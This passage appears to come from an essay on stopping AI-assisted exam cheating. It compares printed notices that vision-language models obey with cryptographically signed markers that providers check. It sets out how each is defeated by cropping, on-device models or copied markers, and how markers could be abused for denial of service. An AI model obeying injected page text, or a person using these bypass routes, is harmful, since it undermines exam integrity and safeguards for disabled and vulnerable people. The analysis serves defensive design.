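Kwon suggests that exam boards and AI providers could instead agree on an authenticated marker. A board would register an exam in advance, and participating providers would refuse to help with marked pages during the exam. Kwon gives no detailed design, but the marker could be a printed code with a digital signature. Ordinary software at the provider would check the signature and the time before the picture reached the model.

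| | Written notice | Authenticated marker |
|---|---|---|
| What makes it work | The VLM follows the text | The provider's software blocks the request |
| Effect of training the VLM to resist injection | Weakens it | None |
| Effect of cropping it out | Defeats it | Defeats it |
| Model running on the candidate's own device | May ignore it | Has no provider to check it |
| How someone could misuse it | Print the notice anywhere | Register a false exam or copy a real marker |

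The marker resolves the conflict with injection defences, but candidates can still avoid it. The Korea Times' *AI cheating is forcing Korea to rethink CSAT* (2026) notes that Google's Gemma 3n can process pictures and text on a device without contacting a server. A candidate could also use a provider that hadn't signed up. Providers could also look for the registered questions, which would make cropping out the marker less useful, but exam boards would have to share the questions before or during the exam.

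A working marker would also give attackers a reliable way to deny service. A signature shows who issued a code, but not whether it is still on the exam paper. Someone could photograph a valid marker and paste copies over hospital signs, and glasses from every participating provider would stop reading them. If each marker expired when its exam ended, the damage would last hours at most. False registrations could do more harm, so providers would need to verify exam boards and offer a quick way to appeal. Kwon also calls for accessibility exceptions, which matter to disabled candidates and to anyone who depends on glasses to read.

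Similar proposals exist for bystanders. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes markers and gestures that tell a device to stop recording, and *BLINDSPOT* (2025) lets bystanders signal their privacy preferences to a camera. Unlike patterned clothing, these signals can prevent the recording itself if the manufacturer supports them. But the same signal would let someone committing an assault switch off the victim's camera, so manufacturers would have to decide when the wearer may override it.
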